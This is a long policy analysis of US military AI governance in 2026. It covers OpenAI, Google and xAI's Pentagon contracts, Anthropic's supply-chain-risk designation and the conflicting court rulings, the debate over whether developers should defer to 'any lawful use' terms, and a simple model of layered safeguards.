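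Senate Majority Leader John Thune now wants to attach the defense act to a package that would also keep the government open after December 11. According to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), he said on December 3 that the act had "come together" well enough to pass and that the text of a deal might appear that weekend. The negotiators could keep, weaken or drop the committee's AI rules. If no defense act passes before the new Congress meets on January 3, all the bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again, this time with a Democratic House.

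Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June, Vinh Nguyen recommended that Congress instead wait for the Pentagon to issue the new version of Directive 3000.09 and then codify it, so that the military would not have to work under a statute and a directive that disagree. But the update is three months late, and waiting would let the Pentagon decide both when Congress acts and what text it makes permanent. Codifying the 2023 process first would set minimum requirements that the Pentagon's revision could not weaken.

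### What a statute leaves to the executive

Even a statute would leave many of the important decisions inside the Pentagon. The Coons-Reed bill would have the secretary categorize each system by "the appropriate level of human judgment required" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). Congress would require the categorization, but the secretary would decide which category each system belongs in. The Senate draft also repeats the directive's undefined phrase, although its requirements for manual control and records give a judge or an auditor something more specific to check.

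Senate bill 4656 defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the directive. Enacting this definition would stop a later secretary from quietly narrowing it. It would also write the definition's main weakness into law, which is that it doesn't cover software that recommends a target to an officer.

Interrogation law shows how far an administration can stretch a statute by interpreting it. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners. President Bush signed the law but said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, and in 2007 the Justice Department secretly concluded that the CIA could still deprive prisoners of sleep for days. A 2015 law left less room for interpretation because it limits interrogators to the techniques listed in a specific published manual, requires regular reviews to ensure that those techniques do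 not involve force, and makes the Pentagon publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" within about 60 days unless Congress authorizes them, but it does not define the word. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk. In November 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on suspected drug boats. This argument is stronger when a weapon puts fewer Americans in danger, so drones and autonomous weapons could weaken the 60-day limit.

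Courts can enforce such rules only if someone is able to sue. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion because it had lost business and could cite statutory limits. A person tracked by a secret system, or a family abroad whose house a drone hit by mistake, would usually find it much harder to get a court to hear their case. None of the main 2026 proposals is known to give such people a new right to sue, so enforcement would rest mostly with Congress, which can hold hearings and withhold money. Congress would also have to keep the law in force. Section 702 had strong support in both parties, but it expired in June 2026 because lawmakers could not agree on how to renew it.

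## Have developers relied on government rules or kept their own limits?

In 2024, none of the largest American AI developers left the limits on military use entirely to the government. By mid-2026, most of those supplying the Pentagon's classified networks had agreed to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, some with conditions. Anthropic had refused, and two federal courts had reached opposite results on what the Pentagon could do to a company that refuses.

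### How the companies' own rules loosened

Anthropic's general usage policy, written for the public, ruled out much of what an intelligence agency does. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Anthropic decided on exceptions case by case. One factor was how much independent and democratic oversight an agency had, so government rules already affected the company's decisions, but only as evidence about the customer.

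OpenAI's policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. On October 24, 2024, the day President Biden signed NSM-25, OpenAI published a statement welcoming the memorandum. The statement also listed the company's own values for choosing national-security work and repeated that customers could not use its technology to hurt people, destroy property or develop weapons. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. Shooting down a drone destroys property, so OpenAI evidently read its rule as allowing an exception for defense.

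Other developers also loosened their limits. Meta made its Llama models available to US national security agencies in November 2024, although its standard terms forbade military use. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon had not yet demanded these changes. The companies wanted the business, and by July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

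### The January 2026 order

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 made this gradual loosening a requirement. According to Judge Lin's order, the relevant passage was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition office 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also instructed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

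The second instruction affects which models the Pentagon buys and how it words its contracts. It does not mention refusals that a developer has trained into a model.

The order binds Pentagon officials. A company that dislikes the term can decline it and lose the sale, as usually happens when a buyer and a seller disagree. Anthropic had faced the same demand since the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to commercial models.

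### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work late on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic passed. The next day it published what it described as the key clauses, but the full contract is not public.

The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It adds that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The effect of this clause depends on how often those rules require human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so a drone that had passed its tests and senior review could probably choose its own targets without breaking the clause. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions.

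For surveillance, the original text listed the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities, and, consistent with them, barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Agencies read Executive Order 12333 as allowing them to buy Americans' location data. The text arguably permitted a project that analyzed such data under the agency's procedures, because those procedures would mean the monitoring was not "unconstrained".

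Critics made this point within hours, and OpenAI amended the agreement on March 2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed and the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new text, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons" and nationals. The text adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought from commercial sources. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a further change to the contract.

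On paper, the amended clause covers the largest gap in the surveillance rules, which is that no statute, memorandum or court decision clearly forbids the Pentagon from buying such data and analyzing it with a model. It still has loopholes. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow a project that targets foreigners but also sweeps in Americans. The clause also opens by tying itself to applicable law, so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only unlawful surveillance. But the clause specifically mentions purchased data, and because buying that data is generally treated as lawful, the mention would have very little effect under that reading. The term "U.S. persons" also mostly excludes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

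### Does the agreement freeze the rules?

OpenAI said publicly that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. The published wording supports this claim most strongly for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by date (January 25, 2023). If the Pentagon's overdue revision of the directive weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could insist on the old ones.

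The clause about human control has no date and refers to whatever "Department policy" requires, which most naturally means policy at the time of use. The surveillance clause names statutes by the year Congress passed them, which does not necessarily exclude later amendments. Another part of the contract might clarify this, but without it, an outsider can confirm OpenAI's account for only one directive, and fixing that directive in its 2023 form also preserves its permission for autonomous weapons.

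The parties can amend the contract again whenever both agree, as they did after three days. Public criticism led to stricter terms in that amendment, but a later one could loosen them without the public knowing.

### The controls OpenAI kept

OpenAI argued that its technical controls protected people better than a usage policy could. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It runs its own safety filters, which it can update, and some of its security-cleared engineers work alongside the customer. Altman reportedly told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

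This lets OpenAI see how the customer uses the model, which Anthropic cannot do with Claude Gov. An engineer might notice, or a filter might flag, an analyst's request for profiles of a thousand American protesters. Keeping the model off drones also makes some uses impractical, because a weapon that depends on a distant data center fails when an enemy jams its radio link.

But a model in the cloud can still rank targets or plan a strike. A filter reads the prompt and the answer, which often don't show whether an officer will check the target afterwards or where a list of phone locations came from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and he later apologized for the memo's tone. His technical objection still holds for uses that depend on facts outside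 the conversation, including both uses Anthropic refused.

OpenAI may also find these controls hard to keep. NSPM-11, signed three months later, seeks to make suppliers unable to disable AI that troops depend on. Nothing public shows whether the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to give up its filters or its control of the servers.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified systems in February 2026, before the deadline for Anthropic, according to news reports. It has published no limits of its own for this work. SpaceX had announced its acquisition of the company on February 2.

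Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in late April that allows its model to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says the model is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. A statement about intended use can help a whistleblower or a congressional investigator, but it gives Google little to enforce. Hundreds of Google employees had asked the company to refuse classified work.

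On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that builds open-weight models. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks. Detailed terms for most of them are not public. Several of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud servers, so their participation shows less about how model developers see their responsibilities.

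| Developer | Permission | Known limits | Known technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Named laws and Directive 3000.09; no deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Cloud only, with its own filters and cleared staff |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly | A statement about unintended uses, without a veto | Must reportedly help adjust filters on request |
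| xAI | All lawful uses, reportedly | None published | None published |
| Anthropic | Refused the term | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Training only, once the customer has installed the model |

OpenAI defers to government rules, but with conditions. xAI appears to defer fully, and Google nearly does. Under the reported terms, the customer partly directs Google's technical safeguards.

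### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic also gave up most of its restrictions. Judge Lin's order describes emails in which Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei wrote that the company based its remaining limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

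Amodei's public statement of February 26 presented the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance differently. Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defense, but said current models were too unreliable to run them and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. That limit could expire as the technology improved. On surveillance, Amodei objected to what AI could do with the records of Americans' movements and web browsing that the government already buys, so the limit did not depend on reliability in the same way.

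In the leaked memo, Amodei wrote that in the last days of bargaining the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about analyzing "bulk acquired data", which covered the scenario that worried it most. Only his account is public. If it is accurate, the dispute was about a real use as well as the principle of who decides. Within days, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's language on purchased data. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account unless officials thought OpenAI's wording restricted them less or the public reaction had changed their minds.

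Michael's main complaint was about control. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but having to phone a vendor during an operation is an obvious problem for a commander. The Pentagon described the offer as a demand for an "approval role". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits.

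The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use, and the government did not dispute this.

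### The deadline and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no other vendor had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

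Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went far beyond ending a contract, since taken literally it would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll.

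The formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Congress enacted section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010 because it feared sabotage of military computer systems. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks from "any person" and lists product manipulation as well as sabotage. Anthropic had to challenge its designations under the two laws separately, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive review of exclusions under the 2018 act. It filed both cases on March 9.

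| | Section 3252 case | 2018 act case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Bad motive required? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice before the exclusion? | Required | Not required, given the need for speed |
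| Result | Set aside, August 27 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25 |

The two courts also ruled differently while the cases were pending. Judge Lin blocked the actions before her on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation during the war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

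### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused section 3252.

Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252 protects developers who state their limits openly. She wrote that the statute is aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that they could no longer trust Anthropic and feared it might secretly poison a future model. Judge Lin found nothing to support that fear, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

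The procedure also appeared improper. Pentagon regulations require the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, and it was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

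On free speech, Judge Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and in his memo Michael had held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. The two limits had been in place for about two years while the Pentagon gave the company security clearances and praised its work, so she did not believe the limits alone had led to the punishment. The government's dealings with Anthropic over Mythos, a later model with strong cybersecurity skills, made the government's fears harder to believe. White House officials discussed working with the company on the model in April, and news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

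Under this ruling, a developer that keeps its own limits can still lose Pentagon contracts. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending contracts with Anthropic. The order does protect Anthropic from losing its civilian government customers and its unrelated business with military contractors as punishment for public criticism.

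The ruling does not settle the harder case of a developer that declines the "any lawful use" term privately, makes no public statement, and is excluded by an official who does not insult it. Judge Lin's free speech finding rests on evidence this developer would not have, and she did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. The developer would have to rely mainly on the limits in the statute. Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers failed because the company had not developed the argument enough, so another company could raise it again.

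### The Washington ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic shaped Claude with noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

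The judges also disagreed about the cause of the exclusion. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. The judges differed partly because the courts reviewed different acts. Judge Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, both full of hostile language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the formal exclusion. But both courts had Michael's memo and drew different conclusions from it.

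The majority held that the Pentagon could give notice after acting because it needed to move quickly. Anthropic did not see the determination itself until March 19, sixteen days after it was dated, according to the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026). The company then responded, and Hegseth, who had made the original decision, denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority treated any earlier procedural error as harmless because Anthropic had since contested the decision and lost.

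Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate", which appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but this reverses her position, probably because a "not" was left out. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

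In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's one strong textual point was that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018. That change settles who can pose a risk but not what they must do to pose one, which is the subject of the dissent's argument.

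### How far the Washington ruling reaches

If the majority's reading stands, a developer that refuses the "any lawful use" term risks losing more than the contract, because the Pentagon can keep its model out of military systems altogether, even when another contractor supplies it. That hurts a company that sells mainly through partners, as Anthropic did. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some may do so even where the law does not require it, because separating military from civilian work costs money.

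The definition could also cover companies that signed. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs filters that can block a prompt. On the majority's reading, these could count as manipulating a product in a way that denies its function, whatever the motive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough. All frontier models are unpredictable to some degree, so the main difference between an excluded company and an accepted one is whether the secretary trusts it.

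A developer might therefore gain less safety than it expects by accepting the term. In the California case, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. Judge Lin read this as conceding that signing on February 27 would not have protected the company. That reading may go too far, since the companies that did sign have kept their contracts. But they still depend on officials' goodwill, and the next secretary could distrust a different company.

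Both rulings leave in place some limits on the Pentagon's power. The D.C. Circuit did not revive Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the government had conceded that the ban had no basis in the statute. The decision also does not require civilian agencies to stop using Claude. The majority did not have to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a company over a limit the Pentagon had accepted in a signed contract and later regretted, or over a refusal that testers knew about when they approved the model.

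In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, found the decision troubling and warned of more uncertainty for contractors. Retired military officers, former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, had also filed briefs for Anthropic. Only one outside brief supported the Pentagon, though the number of briefs has no legal weight. The OpenAI and Google employees' support for Anthropic shows that the worry extends to people whose employers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

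### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

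Morse predicted that the court would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed decisions that sided with the executive. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment while the full court considered the case, but it would not by itself lift the exclusion. The court could also correct only the procedure, for example by requiring notice before an exclusion, and leave the broad definition of a supply chain risk in place. The Pentagon could then give notice and exclude the next developer that refused its terms.

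The request was still pending in late November, and neither side has announced a settlement. The government had also appealed Judge Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, where both parties agreed to pause the case until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Either dispute could reach the Supreme Court, and the appeals could outlast the two-year agreement that Anthropic signed in July 2025.

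## Should a developer defer to government rules?

Almost everyone in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon is free to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. They disagree about whether a company that sells to the military should give up its own limits on how its AI is used.

### The case for deference

Supporters of deference argue that elected leaders and their appointees, not companies, decide when and how the country uses force. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", according to Judge Lin's order. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting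 government authority in Anthropic case* (2026), AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill, objected to leaving control of operations to a "private permission structure". Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review the target lists.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to agree. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, points out that democracy lets the public choose who runs the military but does not oblige private citizens to supply their work on whatever terms the government sets. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, is more sympathetic to the Pentagon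 and says nobody would want Lockheed Martin choosing the missions of an F-35, but he still concludes that a company can keep its limits and lose the business. O'Neill answers that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country and then decide when the country may use its product. That would be a fair complaint against a supplier that changed its terms midway, but Anthropic's two limits were there from the start.

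Leamer's comparison also leaves out the crew. Ford's bombers needed people to fly them, and those people could refuse an unlawful order. A model may do some of the crew's work, so its developer, unlike Ford, has to decide during training whether it will ever refuse.

Supporters of deference also argue that officials answer to courts, Congress and voters, while a company's chief executive does not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, rather than "profit-seeking corporations". He agreed with Judge Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. But courts and voters can't hold officials accountable for actions they don't know about. Accountability is therefore a much better argument for deferring on visible decisions, such as going to war, than on secret ones, such as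 building a classified database.

Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost two Americans backed letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products for every one who thought the military should be free to use them as it likes. The poll is evidence against the claim that such limits are unpopular, but it doesn't give a company a mandate to write them.

The Pentagon's most practical argument is that a supplier's veto is a risk. According to Bloomberg Government, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", and that its software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter, or attach conditions to its technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. The Internet Governance Project's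 *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) adds that future combat is too unpredictable for limits set in advance.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, and that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. A commander can plan around a limit known before the contract is signed, for example by keeping a second supplier for the excluded work. An unexpected refusal is more dangerous. Swingle's worry is a good reason to make developers disclose what their models will refuse and to let the Pentagon test for those refusals, but it is a weaker reason to remove every limit.

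Known limits still burden the government. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's possible uses of Claude. People who have run national security agencies disagree about how much weight that burden deserves. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials urged the full court to rehear the case, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

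Companies also lack the context to judge missions. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, gives an example, discussed by Wiblin, of a contract term against targeting innocent civilians. Even a term that sounds this harmless requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and a software company rarely has the military intelligence to do so. Amodei conceded much of this when he said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

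A ban on a whole category of use takes less context to apply than a decision about one mission, although its boundaries can be unclear. The Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" technically imprecise. But Luckey's point also applies to government rules, because officials have to interpret "lawful" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". Deferring to the government changes who interprets the words but doesn't make them clearer. A developer that wants to keep a limit should write it so that an officer can apply it without calling the company.

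Another argument for deference is that a developer's refusal may achieve little. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reasons that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will let a private company control it independently. Wiblin answers that Thompson may be right about how governments behave, but that this doesn't justify the behavior. He adds that a government afraid of private control over AI would have acted against the whole industry, whereas the Pentagon punished one company while signing deals with its rivals.

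The other argument, that another vendor will take the work, is harder to answer. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the government's requirements "migrate" when a vendor declines. OpenAI had a deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline. A company that refuses keeps its own model out of a use, but it may only delay the use itself. Refusing can still have indirect effects, as when the publicity around Anthropic's refusal helped push OpenAI to tighten its surveillance terms.

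### The case against deference

Critics object first that the government, which uses the AI, also writes the rules and can rescind them. On the Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on a Pentagon guideline, and that the Pentagon was happy to agree because it could change the guideline. The repeal of NSM-25 three months later showed how quickly a presidential rule can be rescinded.

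Defenders of deference can reply that companies rescind their rules too. OpenAI and Google both dropped limits on military work before the Pentagon demanded it. A company's board can loosen a usage policy quickly, without a vote in Congress or a public hearing. The risk that government rules will be rescinded is therefore a better argument for putting them in statute than for trusting companies.

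The next objection is that officials often interpret "lawful" in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security lawyer, reports that Justice Department lawyers under President George W. Bush claimed he could authorize the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Agencies also gave ordinary words unusual meanings, so they could gather records on millions of Americans and say they had not "collected" them until an analyst searched the database. A developer that permits all lawful uses may therefore be permitting something its own lawyers would consider illegal.

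The developer also has little chance of stopping such a use in time. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government typically has to keep performing the contract and seek relief later, usually in money. This can take months or years.

Government lawyers know classified facts that a company's lawyers do not, and their secret interpretations of the law get some scrutiny. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over President Bush's surveillance program, which later came under the surveillance court's supervision, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. But the correction took more than a decade and relied on officials who knew about the program and were prepared to lose their jobs.

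Law also lags behind what AI makes possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls "lawful" a minimum standard that will look less reliable as AI advances. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that reads every message in a huge database and assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. This used to be too expensive to do, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. Agencies can already buy much of the data.

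Rozenshtein agrees that "lawful" covers more than it used to, but he warns against letting chief executives set the missing limits. He imagines a different administration in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might object to xAI's. Congress also sometimes leaves a practice legal on purpose. A developer could meet part of this objection by promising that its limit on a use will lapse once Congress passes a law on that use, which would leave the final decision to Congress.

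Finally, the developer may know best where its model fails. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its own limits, and it has studied Claude far longer than any customer. But it cannot see how the military uses the model, so the Pentagon knows more about how Claude performs on military work.

### Limits based on reliability and limits based on values

A developer can refuse a use because the model isn't fit for it, or because nobody should do it. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* distinguishes uses that undermine democratic values from uses that today's technology cannot perform safely and reliably. One way to tell which reason applies is to ask whether the developer would still refuse if the model worked perfectly.

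Suppose a developer's tests show that in heavy dust its model mistakes 3 out of 100 civilian trucks for military ones. The developer is well placed to measure that error rate but not to decide whether it is acceptable, which depends on the alternatives. A tired crew might misidentify 5 out of 100, or the mission might be able to wait for better weather. If the developer hands over its results and the Pentagon's testers can check them, leaving the final decision to a commander is fairly easy to defend.

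Deferring on the facts is much harder to defend. A developer that knows about the error should not sign a contract that describes the model as fit for the work. This holds even in the F-35 comparison, where Lockheed Martin doesn't choose the jet's missions, but pilots and planners still need to know how fast and how high it can safely fly. The argument for deferring on acceptable risk also gets weaker if the government can't test properly itself, and the Pentagon has cut its operational testing office by about half.

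In ordinary policy disputes, such as whether to use AI in asylum cases, deference is easier to defend when a limit rests on values than when it rests on technical facts. Anthropic's engineers have no special expertise in how much surveillance a free country should allow, and elected officials have a much better claim to settle it. The company can still decline the work, as any supplier can.

The case for deference does not cover uses that would weaken the courts, elections or press, because it depends on those institutions to hold officials accountable. For example, an official who wants to score voters for loyalty cannot reasonably argue that a developer should defer to him because those voters can remove him. For such uses, a limit based on values is easier to justify than one based on reliability, because a more accurate model would do more harm.

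Companies could stretch this exception to cover any cause they care about. To prevent that, a developer would have to define the exception narrowly before signing and apply it to presidents of both parties. A ban on bulk profiling of citizens could meet that standard, but a general right to refuse "undemocratic" uses would be too broad.

Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons for its surveillance limit. It warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, a problem that better engineering could fix. It also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a moral objection that engineering can't resolve. Its weapons limit was mostly about reliability. A company should say which reason applies to which use, because if it presents a moral objection as a technical one, it will have trouble explaining why it still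 objects once the model improves.

### How much protection does a second layer add?

A calculation shows what a developer gives up by deferring. Let *g* be the probability that government rules stop a particular misuse, and *d* the probability that developer safeguards stop it. If the two layers work independently, the misuse gets past both with probability (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*), so together they stop it with probability 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*).

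Nobody has measured how often government rules or developer safeguards stop misuse of military AI, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose government rules stop the misuse 60 percent of the time and developer safeguards stop it 50 percent of the time. Together they stop it with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80 percent. If the developer defers completely, that figure falls to 60 percent, and the misuse succeeds 40 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

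But that assumes both layers constrain the person who wants the misuse. A cabinet secretary, unlike an analyst, may be able to both cancel a contract and waive a rule. If *r* is the probability that one person can remove both layers before acting, the chance of stopping the misuse is (1 − *r*) × [1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)]. The table uses the same values of *g* and *d*, and assumes that with full deference the same person could remove the government rules with probability *r*.

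| Who wants the misuse | Chance of removing the layers (*r*) | Stopped by government rules alone | Stopped by both layers | Gain from developer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst acting alone | 0 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| An agency head | 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| A cabinet secretary or president | 0.9 | 6% | 8% | 2 points |

Developer safeguards add the most protection against junior staff who break the rules, but very little against the officials who could do the most damage. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is an example of a senior official removing a developer's limits.

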